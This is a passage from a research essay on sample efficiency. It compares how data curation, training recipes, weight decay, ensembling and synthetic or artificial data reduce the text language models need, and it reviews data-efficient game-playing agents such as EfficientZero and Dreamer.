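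The overlap makes it hard to say how much each change contributed. Assuming all three savings are relative to the same 2019 starting point, changing the corpus first gives a 12-fold saving, which the new recipe then multiplies by only 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold saving, which the new corpus then multiplies by about 4. The geometric mean of the two orders is about 7 for data and 2.1 for recipes, so data still contributed more, but how much more depends on how one divides the overlap.

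The experiment tests data quality much more than quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute budget of 10¹⁹ operations is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. That is less text than OpenWebText contains, so the newer corpora's greater size can't have helped much. The result supports Millidge's argument about better text, but it doesn't measure what developers gained by moving from billions of tokens to trillions.

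Results at this scale may not hold for frontier models, which use more than a million times as much computation. Patel and Han think careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. A larger model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, excellent selection. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study that found filtering becomes less useful as computation grows, and that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all.

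Better recipes may help more at large scale. Patel and Han suspect that work on recipes has mainly been valuable for making huge training runs possible, by preventing numerical breakdowns and fitting models into the available memory. Those problems didn't arise in their small runs. They also didn't test synthetic (machine-written) data, expert-written data or post-training. They expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars because they couldn't tune every setting. The experiment is good evidence that curation mattered more than recipes for small models on easy tests, but it doesn't justify applying the three-to-one ratio to frontier models.

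### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) mainly found that the savings grow with scale. They tried to identify the innovations behind Ho and colleagues' estimate, which adds up to a saving in computation of about 22,000-fold by 2023. When they trained small models with and without well-known improvements, most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9 from the baseline, although multiplying the separate savings predicted 21.7. Overlapping savings, as in Patel and Han's experiment, are evidently common.

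The baseline was an LSTM, the type of network most language researchers used before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its context. Gundlach and colleagues found that the loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is computation, so the transformer's advantage grows as computation increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, where the trend among notable models stood in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving in computation from switching to transformers.

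The other large gain came from rebalancing model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, finding that data should grow about as fast as model size. At the same 2023 budget, the correction is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computation.

Including smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of 3,360 times, or 11.7 doublings. The move to transformers and the rebalancing account for 10.3 of those doublings, or 88%. The total is very uncertain because their models had at most 29 million parameters and they extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to about 36,000 times, though the two big changes still account for most of the saving.

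A method that scales better than older ones can make progress seem continuous after invention has stopped. If a developer adopts transformers in 2018 and then only adds computation, the saving relative to an LSTM still grows every year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of their network for each token. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as compute budgets rise, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Forethought cites studies that found larger gains from mixture-of-experts models and found that these gains grow with scale, so the factor of two may be too low.

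*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress has brought much larger gains at large scales. This makes a saving of three or ten times a year weaker evidence of a steady supply of better learning methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. That is close to the 24% a year that Patel and Han measured for recipes, but Byrnes relies heavily on results from Gundlach and colleagues and says he has no experience of training language models.

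### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most gains to methods, while Patel and Han attribute most to data. Both can be right because they measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and measured loss on held-out text from that dataset, so their experiments couldn't detect any benefit from better data. From other studies, they estimated the gain from data selection at no more than about threefold, and they left it out of their total. Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of news text.

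Loss measures how well a model predicts every kind of text in the test set, including names, dates and turns of phrase that matter little for solving problems. Benchmarks test a much narrower set of skills, so training on textbooks and worked exercises can raise exam scores a great deal while barely improving, or even worsening, the model's predictions of ordinary web pages.

Patel and Han found examples of this disagreement. At their largest budget, the recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored lower on OLMES than the GPT-2 recipe but had a better loss on FineWeb-Edu, an educational corpus. Models trained on another corpus, the Pile, scored much lower on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, which probably help little with simple multiple-choice questions in English. A test of programming or law might have favoured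 it.

The size of the gain from data therefore depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison in which a newer corpus, DCLM, reportedly cut the computation needed by a factor of ten relative to older datasets. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Those experiments used 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, so the benefit of better data isn't limited to the tiny models that Patel and Han trained.

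Neither loss nor benchmark scores are clearly better for judging sample efficiency. Loss covers more of what a model has learned, but it gives weight to trivia. Benchmarks are closer to measuring what people want from a model, though developers can more easily train for them. Patel's claim is mainly about useful skills, so benchmark results are more direct evidence about it, provided that developers didn't choose the new data to suit the benchmark.

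### From computation to data

We can use these savings in computation to estimate savings in data. Training computation is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If developers increase both in the same proportion, computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the saving in data is the square root of the saving in computation. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold saving from better recipes would then correspond to about a 1.9-fold saving in data over six years, or about 10% less data each year.

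This conversion assumes that the newer recipe also uses a smaller model. Keeping the older model's size could save more data, because larger models learn more from each token. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected scaling law, the newer recipe would then need about 3.3 times less data. Both figures are far smaller than the 3,700-fold growth in training corpora and the thousands- to millions-fold gap that Patel sees between people and models.

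The conversion fails when the balance between parameters and tokens changes, as it did with the 2022 correction. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with 1.3 × 10²² operations available who followed the older advice would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. Under the newer advice, a model of 3.2 billion parameters would reach the same loss after about 180 billion tokens, using 3.7 times less computation but four times as much data. One of the two largest sources of "algorithmic progress" in recent years therefore made training less sample-efficient.

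The NanoGPT speedrun competition gives more direct evidence that is less favourable to Patel. Contestants try to train a small model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as fast as possible, using at most about 124 million active parameters for each token. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that their improvements over a GPT-2-style baseline amount to a 1.6-fold reduction in computation a year from 2019 to 2026, or nearly 30-fold in total. Since model size hardly changes, most of that reduction probably comes from using fewer tokens, though some entries also reduced the computation needed for each token.

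This is real progress in sample efficiency, and much more than the two- or threefold saving inferred from Patel and Han's recipes. The difference may be partly because standard published recipes lag behind the best known tricks. But contestants tune everything to a single target, and the competition's founder has said that some of their innovations probably won't work at larger scales. A 30-fold data saving on one small task is therefore a generous estimate of how much training methods have improved in general.

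Gundlach also looked at data quality. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. His model used fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while GPT-2 had probably processed about 100 billion. But GPT-2 trained on the same text many times and probably had a poor balance between model size and data. Gundlach concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it", and attributes only a factor of two to four to the quality of the text itself.

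### Whether better-chosen data is better learning

The twelvefold saving from newer corpora shows that developers have become better at choosing text, not that models have become better at learning from it. Similarly, a student given a well-chosen reading list will master a subject from fewer books than one who picks books at random, even if both learn equally fast.

Chollet's formula supports this view because it counts only relevant new information as experience. Filtering out spam removes almost none of that information, so it hardly changes the score.

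The case for counting curation as learning is stronger if the learner does the choosing. A student who can tell which books are worth reading has a valuable skill, and UltraFineWeb's filter is a trained model. One could treat the filter and the language model as a single learner, but then all the text that the filter read and rejected would also count as data, and by that measure the system may need more data than GPT-2 did.

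For a developer who wants a capable model, it may not matter whether gains came from better methods or better data, since a 12-fold saving is equally useful either way. The distinction matters more for predicting what happens when good text runs out. Patel and Han point out that most of the corpora they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and that selection can improve a fixed stock only so far. In a field with only a few thousand pages of writing, all of it good, there is nothing to filter out, so only a better way of learning would help.

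## Experiments that hold the amount of data fixed

Training two methods on the same text is a more direct way to test whether one learns more than the other. Researchers fix a corpus, usually a small one, use as much computation as they like on each method, and compare the losses on text held out from training. Since they can't add or filter text, a lower loss has to come from better use of the same data. These experiments also imitate a future that many developers expect, in which computation is plentiful and good new text is scarce.

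Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, which is about as much language as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. A compute-optimal model for that much text would have only about 10 million parameters, but theirs had 150 million to 1.4 billion.

### Overfitting and weight decay

A developer with spare computation and no more text can train on the same text again or train a larger model. Both helped only up to a point. A 300-million-parameter model improved over the first passes, then got worse on new text because it had begun to overfit, memorising details of its training text that don't recur elsewhere. Increasing the model's size helped even less. With the number of passes tuned for each model, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from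 this standard approach was 3.75.

Stronger weight decay largely fixed the problem. At each training step, weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. A weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so the quirks of a single passage leave little trace. Developers often use a setting of 0.1, as for GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings every increase in size helped, and the loss followed

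L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model halves its distance from the floor of 3.43, whereas in the standard scaling law a doubling removes only about a fifth of the loss due to limited size.

Stronger weight decay lets large models make use of scarce data, but most of the benefit of increasing their size is reached by 1.4 billion parameters. The model of that size already had a data multiplier of 2.09, and by this formula an infinitely large one would reach only 2.29, so this steep improvement doesn't mean that size can substitute for data.

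Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how overfitting depends on model size and repetition. They trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes. The simplest of their formulas is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U,

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra passes. The first three terms are the standard law, with each repeated token counted as if it were new. The last is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per distinct token. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

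The formula leads to different choices about how to spend computation. With 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, a developer who followed the standard law would train a 700-million-parameter model for 10 passes over the data. One who followed the best-fitting version of the new law would train a 2.2-billion-parameter model for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model's loss was about 0.14 lower. Following the standard law with half the budget also gave a lower loss than following it with the full budget, because it meant training a smaller model for fewer passes. Some of the available gain in sample efficiency therefore needs no extra training computation, although the larger model takes more computation to run.

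### Averaging many models

Kim and colleagues got a bigger improvement from ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They trained the models on the same text, but gave each one different random starting weights and a different ordering of the text. One theory is that ensembling helps because text usually contains several clues to what comes next, and a single network tends to rely on one of them. If one model relies on a paragraph's topic and another on its grammar, their average uses both.

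An average of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The full set of estimates for 200 million tokens was:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with each model tuned for averaging | 3.27 |
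| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

For the fourth row, they trained each model for longer and with less weight decay than would be best for a model used alone. Each model overfits a little more, but the models probably learn more varied patterns, and averaging cancels many of their individual mistakes.

The multiplier of 5.17 comes from the last row. It is extrapolated from at most five models at each of four sizes, first to an infinite number of models and then to infinite size. The multiplier of 3.75 that they measured with five large models is more reliable. They repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a multiplier above 5 each time. Their fitted curves imply that the multiplier would stay about the same for larger corpora, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 20,000 times as many tokens as their largest corpus contained.

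An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use because every model in it has to run for each prediction. Distillation, which trains one model on text that another has generated, avoids most of this computation. A single 300-million-parameter model distilled from an ensemble of eight reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. More surprisingly, a 300-million-parameter model distilled from just one model of the same size did better than the model it was distilled from. The generated text contained no facts beyond those in the original 200 million tokens, so the second model must have learned more from the same information. One explanation is that the second model, which starts from different random weights, combines what the first learned from the data with what it learns itself.

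The improvement also carried over to question answering. On three easy benchmarks, the best ensemble scored 9% higher on average than the best model trained in the standard way. Kim and colleagues ran these tests only after choosing their methods, so they can't have tuned the methods to the benchmarks.

Their largest multiplier came from mathematics. They took Llama 3.2 3B, a model that had already finished pre-training, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical corpus of 73 billion. Its average score on three tests developed like this:

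| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with repeated passes | 35.8% |
| Average of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. That figure is probably too high, because nearly 4 of the 10 points gained on the 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches (the groups of examples a model processes between updates), and the run on 73 billion tokens didn't have that advantage. A better-tuned run on the full corpus might well have beaten the ensemble.

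### The Slowrun records

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest with the same design. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, close to the BabyLM competition's limit of 100 million words, and try to reach the lowest loss on held-out text. The main track has almost no limit on computation. The table gives some of the records. The multipliers come from a reference curve that Mandal and colleagues published for Nanochat, an ordinary small language model, and the training times are for machines with eight H100 chips.

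| Date in 2026 | Entry | Loss | Training time | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model, strong weight decay | 3.402 | 47 minutes | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 7 hours | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model also imitates the previous one | 3.126 | 16 hours | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Model runs some of its layers several times | 3.045 | 44 hours on two machines | 10 |
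| 23 April | More models and many small changes | 3.001 | 68 hours on four machines | 12 |
| June | Mandal and colleagues' q0 | 2.987 | not given | 12.9 |

Q Labs announced the March entry as a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The entry's models had 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 for every token of text.

These multipliers look much larger than those of Kim and colleagues mainly because they are measured against a weaker baseline. Q Labs says the Nanochat baseline made a single pass over its text, but anyone with only 100 million tokens would train for more than one pass. The first entry, a single model trained for many passes with strong weight decay, already had a multiplier of 3.9. The June record is about 3.3 times as data-efficient as that entry.

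Most of the later gain in the main track came with far more computation. The April entry used about 350 times as much chip time as the first entry, which cost about $12. But another track limits training to one hour on a single machine, and entrants there lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. On the same reference curve, that raises the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1 with hardly any more computation. The improvements included extra connections between layers, averaging a model's weights over training, and a schedule for weight decay. Some of the smallest gains may be luck, since everyone tests against the same held-out text.

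Mandal and colleagues also greatly reduced the compute needed to train an ensemble. They get many models from one training run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate and saving a copy of the model each time the rate reaches its lowest point. When the rate goes up again, the model moves away from the solution it had found and settles on a somewhat different one. They also train each new copy to match the previous copy's predictions. Finally, they use a small amount of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average. This last step is inspired by Solomonoff induction, but it weights models by how well they predict instead of by how short they are.

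The method took 56 passes over the data in total to match an ensemble of eight separately trained models, which took 256. Both gave a data saving of about tenfold on the Nanochat curve.

### Making new text from old

Another way to use computation on a fixed corpus is to generate more text from it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, note that ordinary pre-training treats each document separately, although many are related, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. In their method, a program first finds pairs of similar documents in the corpus. A language model trained on that corpus then learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Finally, the model writes new documents based on ones drawn at random from the whole corpus. For example, given a forum post about coffee shops in San Diego, it wrote an essay on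 espresso machines.

Many developers generate synthetic text with a more powerful model, which in effect adds the data that model was trained on. Yang and colleagues avoid this by generating the text with a model trained only on the fixed corpus. At each of two scales, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens, drawn from three kinds of data: real text repeated 20 times, a mix of repeated and synthetic text, and a much larger set of real text.

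| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Average accuracy with repetition | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from more real text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

The synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the benefit of more real text in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the method, reports a share of up to 60%. The models with more real text had 200 billion distinct tokens in the smaller experiment and 482 billion in the larger. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, as it roughly does on many benchmarks, adding the synthetic text helped about as much as having 3.5 times as much real text in the smaller experiment and 3 times as much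 in the larger.

This is stronger evidence than the Slowrun about training at a realistic scale, but the results for loss are less favourable. On held-out web text, synthetic documents improved perplexity (a measure derived from loss) about half as much as more real text did in the smaller experiment, and only a sixth as much in the larger one. In the larger experiment, 8.7% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. The comparison also counts only the tokens that each final model trained on, which leaves out the computation needed to write the synthetic text.

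Simple paraphrasing seems to be less useful. Qin and colleagues had a small language model rewrite documents as questions, tables and other formats. With 20 tokens per parameter, the rewrites helped models of up to about 50 million parameters more than repeating the original documents did, but repetition worked better above about 190 million.

### Training on patterns before text

A more radical idea is to start with data that contain no language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of grids. Each grid has 144 cells, each in one of ten states, and a small network with random weights determines how each cell changes in response to its neighbours. Every sequence has a different rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the previous ones. If this training taught a general skill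 at finding patterns, it would give a language model a way of learning without giving it knowledge of the world, as evolution may have done for people.

The first results were encouraging. Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on ordinary text. In the main experiments, they ended with 4% to 6% lower perplexity than models that skipped the grids, and they reached those models' final loss up to 1.6 times faster. Lee and colleagues also found that preparing a model on the grids helped more than preparing it on 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

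Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended on the starting values of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens). With the original random values, training on the grids lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Much smaller starting values improved both models, but they improved the text-only model more, and the difference disappeared.

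They also compared the preparation with using the same amount of computation to train on real text. The preparation never lowered the loss more, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the alternative was to repeat them. When the preparation was added to ordinary training, it helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. The models forgot most of what they had learned from the grids once they trained on text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested preparation with artificial data on several languages and found that, for some setups, it helped in some runs but not in others.

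Mixing the grids in throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve results on text. Some artificial data might still teach a language model to learn faster.

### Filling in hidden words

Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, also get more from repeated text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. This may be because the words in a passage can be hidden in an enormous number of combinations, so each pass gives the model a different exercise.

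The doubt about such comparisons has been that the ordinary models had too little weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training both kinds of model on 100 million tokens. At 257 million parameters the losses were:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

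Strong weight decay helped both models and eliminated the diffusion model's advantage. The comparison is slightly unfair to diffusion because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on its loss, but most of the original gap evidently came from weak weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* similarly attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens rather than to diffusion itself.

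Hiding tokens seems to help. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from partly hidden text as well as from complete text, the loss fell at every size they tried. They estimate that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to ordinary models didn't close the gap with diffusion models, but they measured performance mainly on benchmarks, so the two results may not conflict directly.

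The saving from diffusion shrank from threefold to about 1.3-fold when the comparison was with a well-tuned ordinary model, and the gain from cellular automata disappeared when Stern and colleagues improved the baseline. Weight decay and ensembling are more likely to be real improvements, since separate groups have found large gains from them.

### The price in computation

Saving data in these ways makes little sense for a developer who can still get new text. If Kim and colleagues' five large models each made 16 passes over the data, as their tuning rule implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The ensemble of these models did as well as standard training on 750 million tokens. With plenty of text, the same computation could train a compute-optimal model of about a billion parameters on 21 billion tokens.

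The required model sizes are another obstacle. Each of those five models had seven parameters per token of text. At that ratio, a model trained on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would need about 230 trillion parameters, over 140 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has. Developers usually train models on more tokens than the models have parameters, and Kim and colleagues mention models with 2,000 training tokens per parameter.

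The gains also might not be as large for frontier models. The constants that Qin and colleagues fitted imply that, for a model and corpus the size of Chinchilla's, repeating the data any number of times would help at most as much as adding about 60% more text, compared with 400% more for their 600-million-parameter model. But this extrapolates to a model more than 100 times larger than any they trained.

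Large developers already use some of the cheaper methods. Yang and colleagues say a model may see its best documents as many as 30 times in pre-training, and Kim and colleagues note many small models now learn by distillation from larger ones. Neither practice shows that developers are trying to save data, since they may repeat good documents because they prefer them to worse ones, and distil large models because small ones are cheaper to run. Researchers from Apple and Cohere helped with the work on bootstrapped text and cellular automata, so companies are at least studying the problem.

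Fixed-data methods are more immediately useful in fields that have little text. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model for about 150 passes on 10 billion tokens of Python code, and report that it matched ordinary coding models trained on trillions of distinct tokens. Clinical records, robot logs and text in less common languages are also scarce, and developers can't simply buy more.

All these gains are small compared with the human advantage. If the best Slowrun multiplier applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its developers could have used about 2.6 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, which is still about 13,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million for a person. The Slowrun models allow a closer comparison with people, because they train on about half as much language as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. The June record holder answered 49% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy,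 a multiple-choice test of grade-school science on which guessing would get about 25%. Yang and colleagues' model trained on 50 billion distinct tokens got 76%.

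## Game-playing agents, where sample efficiency has long been tracked

Researchers who train programs, called agents, to play video games have measured sample efficiency for years. Games suit this purpose well because the game keeps score and the software counts every action. An agent learns by reinforcement learning from its own play, and it usually starts with random weights, so there is no earlier training to count. Researchers can then read D(p), the amount of data needed to reach performance p, from a training curve.

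Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published curves to measure how quickly sample efficiency had improved. On 57 Atari 2600 games, the sample efficiency of the best method doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. On simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact data about the robot's state, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images. Dorner warns against extending these historical rates into the future. On one simulated walking task, the trend implied that a program would need only a single sample within six and a half years.

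Over the same period, developers used far more data. DQN, the 2015 program that began this line of research, trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play. By 2020 the most ambitious projects used 90 billion frames, nearly 48 years of play. Scores rose about twice as fast without a limit on data as with a limit of 200 million frames. Dorner reads this as a sign that roughly half of the progress came from more data. Patel makes a similar claim about language models.

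Some of the efficiency gain came from tuning. Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm, became more than ten times as sample-efficient when researchers adjusted it for small amounts of data, mainly by updating the network more often per frame of play.

### The Atari 100k test

Since 2019 researchers have mostly used a test called Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The game repeats each action for four frames, so this comes to a little under two hours of play. Researchers then convert the agent's score to a common scale:

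(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Random play therefore counts as 0 and the human score as 1. The human standard is a non-expert, whom *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a person given two hours with the game. The paper also notes that no agent, even with unlimited data, has averaged 80% of the human world records.

SimPLe, the first agent designed for the test, had a median score of 0.14. Two years later, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to exceed the human score on both the mean and the median. DQN had needed 500 times as much data for similar results. Sample efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months between the publication of DQN and that of EfficientZero, whereas Patel and Han's results for language-model recipes imply a saving in data of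 only about 10% a year.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the record again, but progress since then has been less clear. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called EfficientZero V2 the state of the art, and its agent, EMERALD, scored well below it. The agents in *DyMoDreamer* (2025) and *NASDAQ* (2026) also scored well below EfficientZero V2.

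| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| EMERALD | 2025 | 1.34 | 0.51 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| NASDAQ | 2026 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The newer agents weren't all attempts at the record. EMERALD, for example, deliberately does without the search that EfficientZero V2 uses before each move.

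*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) combined five copies of BBF and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. The mean of the middle half of the scores, which ignores extreme results, rose from 0.84 to 0.96, with about eight times the computation. The same calculation on EfficientZero V2's published game scores gives about 1.26, so that older agent still seems to be ahead, although Feigenbaum and colleagues saved computation by using fewer updates than BBF's best setting. A single network about as large as the five together scored only 0.72, so extra size helped only when it was divided among separate learners.

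### What the averages hide

EfficientZero V2 beats the human score on 15 of the 26 games. Its mean normalized score is 2.43, where 1 equals the human score, but a few games account for much of that.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Score on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
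| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The first three games in the table account for nearly half of the total score across all 26. When scores are averaged by the mean, a very high score in Breakout can make up for complete failure in a dozen other games. The median is better, but it would stay the same if the agent scored zero in every game where it is now below human level. The game scores that Wang and colleagues list have a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, which differ slightly from the averages they report.

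The agents fail at these games because rewards are rare. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting all the way across a busy road. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never does this, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Private Eye also rarely gives rewards. A person can guess that the goal in Freeway is to cross the road, and Dubey and colleagues found that such guesses explain much of why people learn new games quickly.

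Even so, the 15 successes are impressive. The agent started with no experience and had about as much practice as the person, who already had a lifetime of experience with objects and games. On those games, the agent learned at least as efficiently as a person, whether or not earlier experience is counted. This weakens the claim that neural networks inherently need thousands of times more data than people. But researchers have been tuning their methods on the same 26 games since 2019, and nobody counts the play used for that tuning.

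### How an agent learns from two hours of play

EfficientZero and its successor get more from each action by learning a model of the game, often called a world model, and practising inside it. The process has four main steps:

1. The agent plays and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got. One network compresses each screen into a list of numbers that describes the situation.
2. A second network learns to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action. The agent compares each prediction with what actually happened. A reward is a single number and is often zero, but a situation consists of hundreds of numbers, so every action teaches the model something even when the player scores nothing.
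3. Before acting, the agent uses this model to try out several actions and their likely consequences. It picks the most promising action, and it also trains itself to choose such actions without a search.
4. The agent returns to its stored experience and searches again with its improved model. A poor player may have lost from a position that a better player would win, so the original outcome is a misleading guide to the position's value. A fresh search gives a better estimate without any new play.

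Small errors in the model add up over a long imagined sequence. EfficientZero reduces one source of error by predicting the total reward over several steps. In Pong, for example, it is easier to predict that a player who doesn't move will soon miss the ball than to predict the exact frame in which the player will lose the point.

These changes were improvements in method. MuZero, on which Ye and colleagues based EfficientZero, had a mean score of 0.56 with the same two hours of play, compared with 1.94 for EfficientZero. The comparison with other agents is less controlled, because EfficientZero also restarted levels early, which gave it more varied experience.

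### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. Its agent, DreamerV3, has a world model, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how well things will turn out. The actor and critic learn from short sequences that the world model generates, each starting from a moment of real play.

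DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain 12 items in order, in a world that is different every time. Every DreamerV3 agent found one within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, but they have already learned the task, so the ratio between the two times doesn't measure sample efficiency.

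On the tasks where Hafner and colleagues varied the model's size, larger models needed less interaction, just as larger language models need less text. Updating the model more times for each step of play also reduced the interaction needed.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, found diamonds without playing Minecraft at all during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players. They trained a world model to predict the video, then to predict the players' actions and rewards, and finally let the agent practise inside the model. In hour-long games of real Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which learned by imitating about 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, rarely got beyond making sticks.

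Dreamer 4 therefore did better than VPT with about a hundredth of the data, but imagined practice accounts for only part of the saving. An agent that simply imitated the paid players also did better than VPT. Better data explains part of the gain, as it does for language models. The paid players' recordings included their real actions, while VPT had to learn from a program's guesses about which keys the YouTube players had pressed.

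Dreamer 4 also used more hours of play than DreamerV3, though it had the harder task of controlling the game with an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

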